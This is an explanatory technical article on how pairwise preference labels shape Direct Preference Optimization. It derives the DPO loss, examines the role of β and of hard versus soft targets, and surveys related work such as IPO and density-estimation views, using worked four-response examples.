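# What pairwise preference data can and cannot express in Direct Preference Optimization

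## Preference pairs, rankings and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) and two responses, a winner and a loser. Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then train the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score highly. DPO aims for the same optimum using one loss function and ordinary gradient descent.

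Developers now mostly run DPO as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 DPO updates between imitation of a teacher model and reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (2026) ends the training of its Arabic-centred models with DPO, and *Ministral 3* (2026) applies it after supervised fine-tuning or, for its reasoning models, after reinforcement learning. For image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten frontier reports and found that their last training stage had settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

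Researchers disagree about how much a winner-and-loser label can express about people's preferences, and about what limits it. Their disagreement depends on a few definitions and one short derivation.

### Policies, pairs and rankings

A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. As Wolfe explains in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y to any prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y | x). DPO trains one policy while keeping it close to a second, the reference policy π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO training.

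To make a pair, a developer samples two or more responses to a prompt, called the candidate set, and asks a judge which is better. The judge may be a paid annotator, another language model, or something much simpler. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues took the openings of 25,000 film reviews, sampled four continuations of each, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. *Ministral 3* describes sampling two fresh responses from the current policy at each step and passing them to a model trained to predict which one is preferred. A response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, regardless of that model's prediction.

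Some preference pairs are made without a judge. *Olmo 3* took every winner from Qwen3 32B and every loser from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, assuming that the larger model reasons better. Training Olmo further to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but DPO on the contrasting pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7 per cent. Such pairs can train a model, but they record which model wrote each answer, so there is no disagreement among judges that a better label could have preserved.

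A ranking puts three or more responses in order. An annotator can rank the responses directly, or a developer can sort them by their ratings. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains ratings of several responses to each prompt on separate criteria. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that the criteria often conflict, so the developer must decide how to combine them before putting the responses in a single order.

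### From scores to choices

Judges disagree, and the same judge may answer the same question differently on another day, so it makes sense to treat a label as a random draw. The preference probability of one response over another is the chance that a randomly drawn judgement favours the first.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, ties these probabilities to scores. Suppose each response y to prompt x has a score r(x, y). Then

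P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. In other words, the log-odds of a win equal the difference of the scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

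The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. At each step a response's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. Multiplying the steps gives

P(y₁ first, y₂ second, …, y_K last) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / Σ_{j ≥ k} exp(r(x, yⱼ)).

With K = 2 the product reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

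### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and the Plackett–Luce model holds exactly. A is named the best of the four in 40 per cent of judgements, B in 35 per cent, C in 20 per cent and D in 5 per cent. The probability that A beats B is A's share divided by the sum of A's and B's shares, 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 0.533. The same calculation gives the preference probability for every other pair.

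| Preference for | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| B | | 0.636 | 0.875 |
| C | | | 0.80 |

The shares 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 form this candidate set's implicit preference distribution, the distribution over responses whose ratios reproduce the preference probabilities. The logarithms of the shares give the responses' scores, up to an additive constant. If D's score is set to 0, then C's is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, B's is ln 7 ≈ 1.95 and A's is ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

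Even though the scores fit perfectly in this example, no single ranking has wide agreement. The most likely ranking is A, B, C, D, with a probability of 0.40 × (0.35/0.60) × (0.20/0.25), or about 0.19. The exact reverse occurs about once in 200 rankings. The example was constructed to fit the scores, but real judgements may not fit any set of scores, and for some sets of preference probabilities no implicit preference distribution exists.

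### Deriving the loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective. The developer wants a policy whose responses earn high rewards, but which doesn't wander far from the reference policy:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

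The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β,

which is the same as the average of log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator inside that logarithm looks like a policy, except that its values over all responses don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

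The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The best policy is π_opt, because Z(x) does not depend on π and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. This policy reweights the reference policy, raising the probability of responses with high rewards and lowering the probability of the rest.

On its own this formula is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round the difficulty by solving for the reward instead:

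r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the two policies. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π_opt, write w for the winner and l for the loser, and ask for the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the data:

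L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log[π_θ(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] ).

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Wolfe points out that DPO still involves reward modelling, contrary to a common belief. The loss has the same form as the one used to fit an ordinary reward model, and the scores are computed from the language model's own probabilities.

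When training starts, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the model's preference probability is 0.5, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Gradient descent then pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength of β times σ(loser's implicit reward − winner's implicit reward). The second factor starts at 0.5, approaches 1 when the loser's implicit reward is much higher than the winner's, and falls to about 0.02 when the winner's is higher by 4. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it does not change if both responses become ten times less probable.

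Dropping Z(x) loses no information about preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt. They also proved that each family of such reward functions has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. The change of variables therefore doesn't rule out any set of Bradley–Terry scores. Any limit on what DPO can learn must come from the labels, the preference model or the training.

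The same substitution works for rankings, so the derivation doesn't confine DPO to pairs. The original paper already included the ranking version. Replacing each score in the Plackett–Luce formula with an implicit reward makes Z(x) cancel at every step, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction equally. The negative logarithm of the product of these fractions is a listwise loss, which uses three or more responses to the same prompt at once.

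### What β does to the preferences

β makes it easy to confuse the distribution of preferences with the policy that results from them. Suppose that training fits the four-response example perfectly, so that the implicit rewards differ by exactly the log-ratios of the shares. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times its share raised to the power 1/β.

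Suppose also that the reference policy gave A, B, C and D equal probabilities. With β = 1, the trained policy splits its probability among the four just as the judges did. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the exponent is 10. Among these four responses, A then gets about 79 per cent, B about 21 per cent, and C less than a tenth of 1 per cent. A's lead over B has grown from 53 to 47 among judges to almost four to one in the model's output, without any error in the fit. A policy can therefore concentrate on A even when the training data recorded the support for B.

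Values of β are hard to compare across reports. Prignano and colleagues set β to 5, fifty times that default, but they average the log-ratio over the tokens of a response, while the original method sums it. For a response thousands of tokens long, the average is thousands of times smaller than the sum, and the larger β partly makes up for that.

### One-hot and soft targets

The DPO loss also has a reading that makes no mention of rewards. A target is a probability distribution that training tries to make the model match. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch: for a target p and a model distribution q over the same responses,

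H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

For a fixed target distribution p, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution q equals p. A one-hot target gives the favoured response probability 1, so the cross-entropy reduces to −log q for that response. A soft target spreads probability over several responses.

Applying this to a candidate set requires a q. Sun and colleagues compute it for each response by raising the ratio π_θ/π_ref to the power β and dividing by the sum of these values over the set. The result is the probability that the response ranks first under Plackett–Luce, with implicit rewards as the scores.

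The choice of target can change which of two models scores better. Suppose the first model's q is 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 for A to D, matching the judges' shares exactly, and the second's is 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. With a one-hot target on A, the first model has a cross-entropy of 0.92 and the second 0.16, so the second scores much better. The first scores better when the judges' shares are used as a soft target, with a cross-entropy of 1.21 compared with 1.86 for the second.

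For two responses, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, write the usual reward-model loss as a cross-entropy in which the label t is either 0 or 1:

−[t log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − t) log σ(r_B − r_A)].

When t = 1 and r_A and r_B are implicit rewards, this is the DPO loss for a pair that A won, so one can read an ordinary DPO label as a one-hot target over the pair. But t can also be a fraction. Setting it to 0.533 gives a soft target for A against B, and the loss is then lowest when the model's preference probability for A over B is 0.533.

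Some developers already train on soft labels. The *Ministral 3* team replaced the hard labels in the DPO loss with probabilities from their preference model, after adjusting that model's temperature to calibrate the probabilities better. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) explains that when the reward model is only 55 per cent confident, the language model learns a correspondingly soft preference. That 55 per cent is one model's estimate, and the judgements of a real panel might not split 55 to 45.

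## The view that DPO aims at the winner alone

Most preference datasets record which of two responses won, but not how many judges would have chosen the other. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes DPO's target too narrow, because it gives the winner in each pair all of the probability and the loser none. Their algebra is exact and explains why DPO can widen the gap between two responses without limit, but it is much less conclusive about how well the trained models perform.

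### From a list of candidates to the DPO loss

Take K responses to the same prompt and write uᵢ for the implicit reward of response yᵢ. The model's distribution q over a candidate set, introduced above, is a softmax of these rewards: each response gets the exponential of its reward, divided by the sum of all K exponentials. The listwise loss is the cross-entropy of q with a target p:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

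When there are only two responses, a winner w and a loser l, and the target is (1, 0), the loser's term has weight 0 and the loss is L = −log q_w. With two responses, the softmax has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, so q_w = σ(u_w − u_l). Substituting this gives −log σ(u_w − u_l), which is exactly the DPO loss. The derivation involves no approximation and no assumption about how judges behave.

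Several groups have reached this result from different starting points. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, treat DPO as a two-class classifier whose correct answer is (1, 0), with the 1 on the winner. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) starts from numerical ratings and gives each response a target probability proportional to exp(rating/temperature). As the temperature falls towards zero, the target becomes one-hot on the best response, and with K = 2 the loss becomes DPO's. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the same limit for a correct response with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0. The correct response's target probability is σ(1), about 0.73, at a temperature of 1. It rises to 0.88 at 0.5 and is within 0.0001 of 1 at 0.1.

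The target (1, 0) covers two responses but puts all of its probability on one of them. Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it is zero for (1, 0). In the running example, the judges' split between A and B, 0.533 to 0.467, has an entropy of 0.691, almost the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for two responses. Their split between A and D has an entropy of 0.349. A label in favour of A has an entropy of zero in both cases.

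All possible distributions over two responses form a line segment, with (1, 0) at one end and (0, 1) at the other. For three responses they form a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplexes, and one-hot targets are their corners. Sun and colleagues describe pairwise DPO as a degenerate case of listwise learning because its labels are always corners, while the judges' preferences usually lie inside.

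Two choices in the derivation are often conflated under the phrase "pairwise limitation": the number of responses, K, and how sharply the target concentrates on the best of them. A pair can have a soft target, as in the *Ministral 3* training described above. Asadi and colleagues show that the Plackett–Luce version of DPO uses hard labels even for full rankings. Given the ranking A, B, C, D, its loss is a sum of three one-hot cross-entropies: one on A among all four responses, one on B among the remaining three, and one on C against D.

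### Why no finite gap is enough

Write g for the gap u_w − u_l between the two implicit rewards. For a soft target that gives the first response probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy is σ(g) − p. It is zero when σ(g) = p, so the best gap is

g = log[p / (1 − p)].

The gap is ln(0.40/0.35) ≈ 0.13 for A over B and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for A over D. Once training reaches these gaps, widening them further raises the loss.

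With p = 1, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 1, which is negative for every g, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap minimises it. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. It approaches zero but never reaches it.

The loss also does not distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. If A wins, the loss curve is the same whether the other response was B or D, although 47 per cent of judges would have preferred B to A and only 11 per cent would have preferred D. At the start of training, when the gap is 0, the slope is −0.5 for both pairs. With the judges' probabilities as soft targets, it would be −0.033 for A against B and −0.389 for A against D. The hard label therefore pushes A and B apart fifteen times as strongly as the soft target would, and A and D apart about 1.3 times as strongly.

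The trained policy can strongly favor one response over another even when the reward gap g between them is finite. The policy's odds for the two responses are the reference policy's odds times exp(g/β), so a small β magnifies even a modest gap, as the four-response example showed. A developer who dislikes this outcome can raise β to keep the policy closer to the reference, but this doesn't work if the gap is infinite.

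### When β loses its hold

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of DPO on this point in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every judge prefers one response to another, the preference probability is 1, which the Bradley–Terry model can produce only if the winner's score is infinitely higher than the loser's. With an infinite difference, the formula for the best policy gives the loser a probability of zero for every value of β, so the penalty for straying from the reference policy no longer prevents such extremes.

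They trace the problem to what DPO and RLHF maximise. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods maximise the average log-odds that one response beats another, minus the penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and small increases in a probability near 1 raise them a lot. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31.

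Preference data are often unanimous even when judges as a whole would disagree. If 80 per cent of judges would prefer one response and a developer asks three of them, all three will favour it about half the time. If the developer asks only one, the data for that pair are always unanimous. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that many datasets have only one judgement per pair, or a few, while the models have billions of parameters. They analysed a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. In every global minimum of the DPO loss, the gap in each pair is infinite for any positive β, so a large β can only slow the gap's growth.

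The proof holds only if the labels never contradict each other. If a second judge picked the loser of a pair, the best gap for that pair would be finite. The proof also describes the limit of endless training, and developers stop long before that. A finite number of training steps produces finite gaps, so early stopping limits the gaps even though the loss does not. How far apart the responses end up then depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, not on how much the judges agree.

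Azar and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows the drift. The policy chose among three responses and had one adjustable number for each. In the three comparisons it trained on, the first response beat the other two and the second beat the third. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved towards giving the first response all of the probability at every value of β they tried. They also warn that DPO drives the probability of responses that never win to zero. Such responses are common in practice, because the space of possible responses is large and the dataset is small, so many responses appear only once. In a language model, changing the probability of one response changes many others, so this three-number experiment confirms the algebra more than it predicts what happens in a real run.

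RLHF has the same theoretical optimum as DPO but may be less affected by this in practice. Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to RLHF's separate reward model. Developers regularise that model, so it underfits the unanimous labels and gives the winner a finite reward advantage. Because the policy then trains on finite rewards, the KL penalty still constrains it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this unintended protection.

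### The winner's share and the winner's probability

DPO aims at the winner only in the sense that it pushes q_w towards 1, where q_w is the winner's share within the pair after division by the reference probabilities. The probability that the policy will write the winning response can fall while q_w rises.

In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 2 per cent and the loser 1 per cent, β is 1, and the soft target for the winner is 10/11. The loss is then lowest whenever the winner is 20 times as probable as the loser. Probabilities of 40 and 2 per cent meet this condition, but so do 0.1 and 0.005 per cent, where the winner has lost 95 per cent of its original probability. Softening the target changes the required ratio, but the loss still doesn't determine either probability on its own.

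Hard labels leave the policy even more freedom. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the loss for a winner and loser with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and finds it lowest where the loser's probability is close to zero, regardless of the winner's. Fisch and colleagues similarly prove that, in their simplified setting, a policy minimises the DPO loss if every loser has zero probability and every winner has more than zero, even if nearly all the probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

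They also studied a model that treats a response as a bag of words, ignoring word order. When the winner and the loser share much of their vocabulary, DPO mostly raises the probability of the words that distinguish the winner. Probability then moves away from the winner towards a response that only repeats the winner's most distinctive word. Real language models take word order into account, but the example shows how a loss with a target of (1, 0) can make the preferred response less likely. It would be equally accurate to say that DPO aims away from the loser.

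### IPO sets a finite gap

Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It replaces the log-odds of winning in the objective with the plain probability of winning. A probability can't exceed 1, so even unanimous preferences leave the penalty with something to do. The loss they derive for a labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

L = (g − 1/2)²,

where g is again the gap in implicit reward. The loss is zero at a gap of 1/2 and rises on either side, so the model loses by overshooting as well as by falling short.

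With IPO, β again controls how close the best policy stays to the reference policy. When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and all judges prefer the first, IPO's best policy gives the first a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases. In the three-response experiment, IPO also stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

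Asadi and colleagues show that the squared error is not the important ingredient in IPO. The gap stays finite because the target is soft. A gap of 1/2 corresponds to a preference probability of σ(1/2), about 0.62, so IPO can be read as training every pair towards a target of (0.62, 0.38). Cross-entropy with that target has its minimum at the same gap. Conservative DPO, another variant, also keeps the gap finite with a soft target. It assumes that a small fraction ε of labels are wrong and uses the target (1 − ε, ε). *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the conservative DPO loss as a weighted mixture of the DPO loss for the label as given and the DPO loss for the label reversed. With ε = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

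However, neither method recovers the information the hard label omits, because each applies one soft target to every pair in the dataset. The table shows the best gaps when A has won a single comparison, alongside the gaps that would reproduce the judges' preferences.

| Pair | Preference probability | Gap that reproduces it | DPO, one label | IPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.533 | 0.13 | unbounded | 0.5 |
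| A over C | 0.667 | 0.69 | unbounded | 0.5 |
| A over D | 0.889 | 2.08 | unbounded | 0.5 |

IPO's gap is almost four times the right size for A over B and about a quarter of the right size for A over D. IPO limits how large the gap can get, but it has no information about the right size for each pair.

The gaps in the third column are not necessarily the right targets for training. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, also objects to IPO's uniform gap but adjusts it in nearly the opposite direction. A reward model first estimates the margin between the two responses. Training then amplifies the preference when the margin is small and dampens it when the margin is large. Rho argues that obvious pairs teach the model little and invite overconfidence, while close pairs contain the subtle distinctions that it has yet to learn.

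Both positions make sense, and the choice between them depends on why judges split 53 to 47. If A is correct and B contains an error that many judges overlook, a policy that strongly prefers A is better than the judges' votes suggest, and amplifying the label helps. If the judges simply have different tastes, amplification exaggerates a slight preference. The preference probability is 0.533 in both cases. Treating narrow and clear wins alike loses information, but it is a training defect only if the developer wants the model to reproduce the strength of the preference.

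### What the algebra settles

Sun and colleagues make four claims about pairwise DPO, some better supported than others. They write that hard labels discard the strength of a preference and any equivalence between responses. This is true of a single label, because the target is (1, 0) whether the winner was slightly better, clearly better or chosen by a coin toss between equals. They also write that the loss on one pair ignores the other candidates, which is true because only the two compared responses appear in q_w.

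They also claim that pairwise training has high variance from one update to the next because each update depends on a single sampled pair, but they give no measurements. The algebra supports part of this claim. With one label per comparison, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 1 if A wins and σ(g) if B wins, so it differs by 1 depending on which judge the developer happened to ask. The variance from this source is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for A against B and 0.10 for A against D. A soft target equal to p removes this variance.

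But a developer has to estimate p. A hundred judgements on one pair would estimate it to within about 0.05. Spread over a hundred pairs, the same judgements would give noisier labels but cover a hundred prompts. One can't tell from the algebra which option makes training steadier. A developer can also take p from a reward model, as *Ministral 3* does, but this replaces the random noise of individual judges with the systematic errors of one model.

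*Listwise Policy Optimization* contains a more detailed argument about stable updates, but it does not provide support here. In a listwise cross-entropy, the gradient multiplies each response's log-probability by qᵢ − pᵢ. These coefficients add up to zero, their absolute values add up to at most 2, and they vanish once the model matches the target. The paper contrasts this with a pointwise loss, which weights each response separately and only pushes probabilities up. Pairwise DPO already has the first two properties, since its coefficients are −(1 − q_w) for the winner and 1 − q_w for the loser, before the common factor β. It lacks only the third, because the model never fully matches a one-hot target at a finite gap. The paper's experiments found smaller and steadier gradients than those of reinforcement learning methods on reasoning tasks, but they did not include pairwise DPO.

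Testing the fourth claim, that the narrow target produces worse models, requires experiments that change only the target. Sun and colleagues' models beat their DPO baselines on average, but their method changed the number of responses, the softness of the target and the mix of criteria at once. *ADPO* (2025) isolates the effect of softness better, in synthetic tests with known noise. Soft labels did better in two of three scenarios where the data shifted between training and testing, while hard labels did better under extreme random noise. Listwise methods scored highest in 11 of the 12 scenarios.

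## The view that many comparisons add up to a full distribution

A dataset can record soft preferences even if every label in it is one-hot. Suppose that 1,000 judges compare A with B, and 533 of them choose A. If g is again the gap between the two implicit rewards, the DPO loss averaged over the 1,000 labels is

−[0.533 log σ(g) + 0.467 log σ(−g)].

This is exactly the cross-entropy with a soft target of 0.533, so the best gap is the same finite 0.13 as for that target.

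On this view, a label is like one toss of a biased coin. One toss gives almost no information about the bias, but a long series measures it, so one-hot labels do no harm if there are enough of them. That may take many labels. With 1,000, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.016, so 533 wins are only about two standard errors from an even split.

### From comparisons to shares

The argument extends from one pair to the whole distribution over responses. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start with a judge who has an implicit preference distribution p\* and who prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p\*(y₁) / [p\*(y₁) + p\*(y₂)]. Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule. It is the Bradley–Terry model with log p\* as the score. The theorem states that if every pair has some chance of being compared,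 a reward function r that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies

exp(r(y)) ∝ p\*(y).

Apart from a constant, the loss is the KL divergence between the judge's and the model's preference probabilities, averaged over pairs. A KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum average is zero, which the model reaches only by matching the judge on every pair. Matching probabilities means matching log-odds, so r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log p\*(y₁) − log p\*(y₂) for all pairs. The functions r and log p\* therefore differ only by a constant, which cancels when exp(r) is divided by its sum over all responses.

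For a short list of responses, the judges don't have to compare every pair. In the four-response example, A beats B with odds of 8 to 7, B beats C with odds of 7 to 4, and C beats D with odds of 4 to 1. Chaining these odds gives the ratio 8 : 7 : 4 : 1, or shares of 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. The predicted probability that A beats D is then 8/9, although nobody compared them.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated judge whose preferences over the numbers from −10 to 10 had two peaks, one narrow and one broad. They drew 32,768 random pairs, generated one label for each, and fitted a small neural network to the labels. The network recovered both peaks. Almost no pair can have appeared twice, so the network must have pooled labels from neighbouring pairs.

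### From shares to a policy

DPO trains a policy directly, and the policy it reaches is generally different from p\*. Dumoulin and colleagues prove the general form of the rule applied earlier to the four responses:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p\*(y)^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β controls how far the policy exaggerates or flattens the judges' preferences. With a uniform reference policy over the four responses, the result is:

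| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.284 | 0.247 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.377 | 0.123 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Every row fits the same soft preferences exactly. At β = 0.01, the policy's odds for A over B are about 630,000 to 1, but the implicit rewards still differ by 0.13 and the model's preference probability for A over B is still 0.533. RLHF has the same optimum, so it produces the same sharpening.

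The reference policy matters as much as the exponent. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. At β = 1, the trained policy produces C 51 per cent of the time and A only 17 per cent, although the judges prefer A to C by two to one. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A's share to 65 per cent.

In simulations at β = 1, 4 and 16, Dumoulin and colleagues found that DPO matched the predicted curve. Language models follow the formula less closely. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations from the OpenAssistant project, with values of β from 1 down to 0.001. They compared its win rate against the starting model with the win rate expected of the theoretical optimum. The two agreed when β was large, but DPO fell short when β was small. The formula describes the result of fully successful training, which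 is apparently hard to achieve when the optimum is sharp.

The meaning of p\* is also open to interpretation. Suppose the judge has an ideal distribution in mind but gives credit only for improvement over the reference policy, so that the log-odds of a choice depend on β log(ideal/π_ref). DPO then recovers the ideal distribution exactly, whatever the value of β. The labels could be identical under either interpretation, so whether the policy has distorted or fulfilled the judge's wishes depends on an assumption about the judge that can't be tested with the comparisons alone.

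Dumoulin and colleagues show that the distribution that explains a judge's choices can be very different from the one a developer would want to sample from. They trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as p\* for a simulated judge. Sampling from this p\* gives long sentences. Under the Luce rule, however, the judge preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to those of 30 or more about 97 per cent of the time, because every extra token lowers a sentence's probability. When they divided each log-probability by the sentence's length, the figure dropped to 5 per cent.

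Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tested which reading fits real data. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on another instruction-following dataset, Magpie-Pro, using either DPO's usual implicit reward or β log π, which leaves out the reference policy. The usual reward produced responses that a separate reward model scored higher. They conclude that the preferences describe the change needed from the reference policy better than they describe the target policy itself. But removing the reference policy also removes the term that keeps training close to a competent starting model, and that alone could lower the scores.

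### What a set of pairs encodes

The theorem assumes that the judges follow the Luce rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a randomly drawn training example has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The preference information in the data is then

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

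The win rate of y against y′ is the share of comparisons between them that y wins, which is 533/1,000 for A against B. It is defined for any collection of pairs, wherever the labels came from, but only for responses that someone might actually compare.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent ω exactly if and only if each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

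for every compared pair. In the example, the numbers are 8, 7, 4 and 1. The condition is strict. Given the odds for A over B and for B over C, A must beat C with odds of exactly 2 to 1. If the judges chose A over C 80 per cent of the time instead of 67, no set of scores would fit, even though majorities would still rank the three A, B, C. (Majorities that form a cycle also break the condition.)

What does training recover when the condition fails? Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss is a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between the data's preference probabilities and the model's. The weight of each pair is how often it appears. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with "closest" depending on which comparisons the developer happened to collect. Here is the best fit for A, B and C if A beats C 80 per cent of the time:

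| Pair | Judges | Fit with equal counts | Fit with ten times as many A–C comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.533 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 0.636 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| A over C | 0.800 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

When each pair is compared equally often, the model's estimated probabilities are wrong for all three pairs. Extra comparisons of A with C improve the estimate for that pair and worsen the other two. Adding more labels in the same proportions would only bring the estimates closer to the same wrong values.

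Pukdee and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on synthetic data. They built two datasets with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, which fitted the first exactly but not the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the target in both cases. The average error in the preference probabilities was 0.028 for the first dataset and 0.066 for the second.

Pairs automatically satisfy the condition when the winner is drawn from a distribution p₊ and the loser is drawn independently from a distribution p₋. The Bradley–Terry score is then log(p₊/p₋). *Olmo 3*'s pairs nearly fit this description, since a large model wrote every winner and a small one wrote every loser. A perfect fit to such pairs would recover how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response. Consistent with the theorem, many comparisons would then yield a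 full set of scores, but those scores would not represent anyone's preference distribution.

If a developer produces each winner by correcting the loser, the two are far from independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such pairs. Independence is sufficient for a fit but not necessary, so their warning is a reason to check the dataset rather than reject it. They also note that this check is difficult for high-dimensional data such as language.

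### One label per pair

Developers rarely have 1,000 labels for the same pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model came from games with many players and repeated matches, whereas language-model datasets contain a limited number of responses, each compared with few others. With so few labels per pair, averaging can only work across different prompts.

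Imagine 1,000 prompts, each with one concise response, one detailed response and one label. Judges prefer the concise response in 533 of the pairs. If the model has a single parameter for conciseness, the loss is the same as for 1,000 labels on one pair, and the best gap is again 0.13. If it has a separate parameter for every response, each gap grows without limit in the direction of its own label. Fisch and colleagues analysed this second case. Whether the labels average to a soft target therefore depends on how much the model shares between prompts, and a language model with billions of parameters lies between these extremes.

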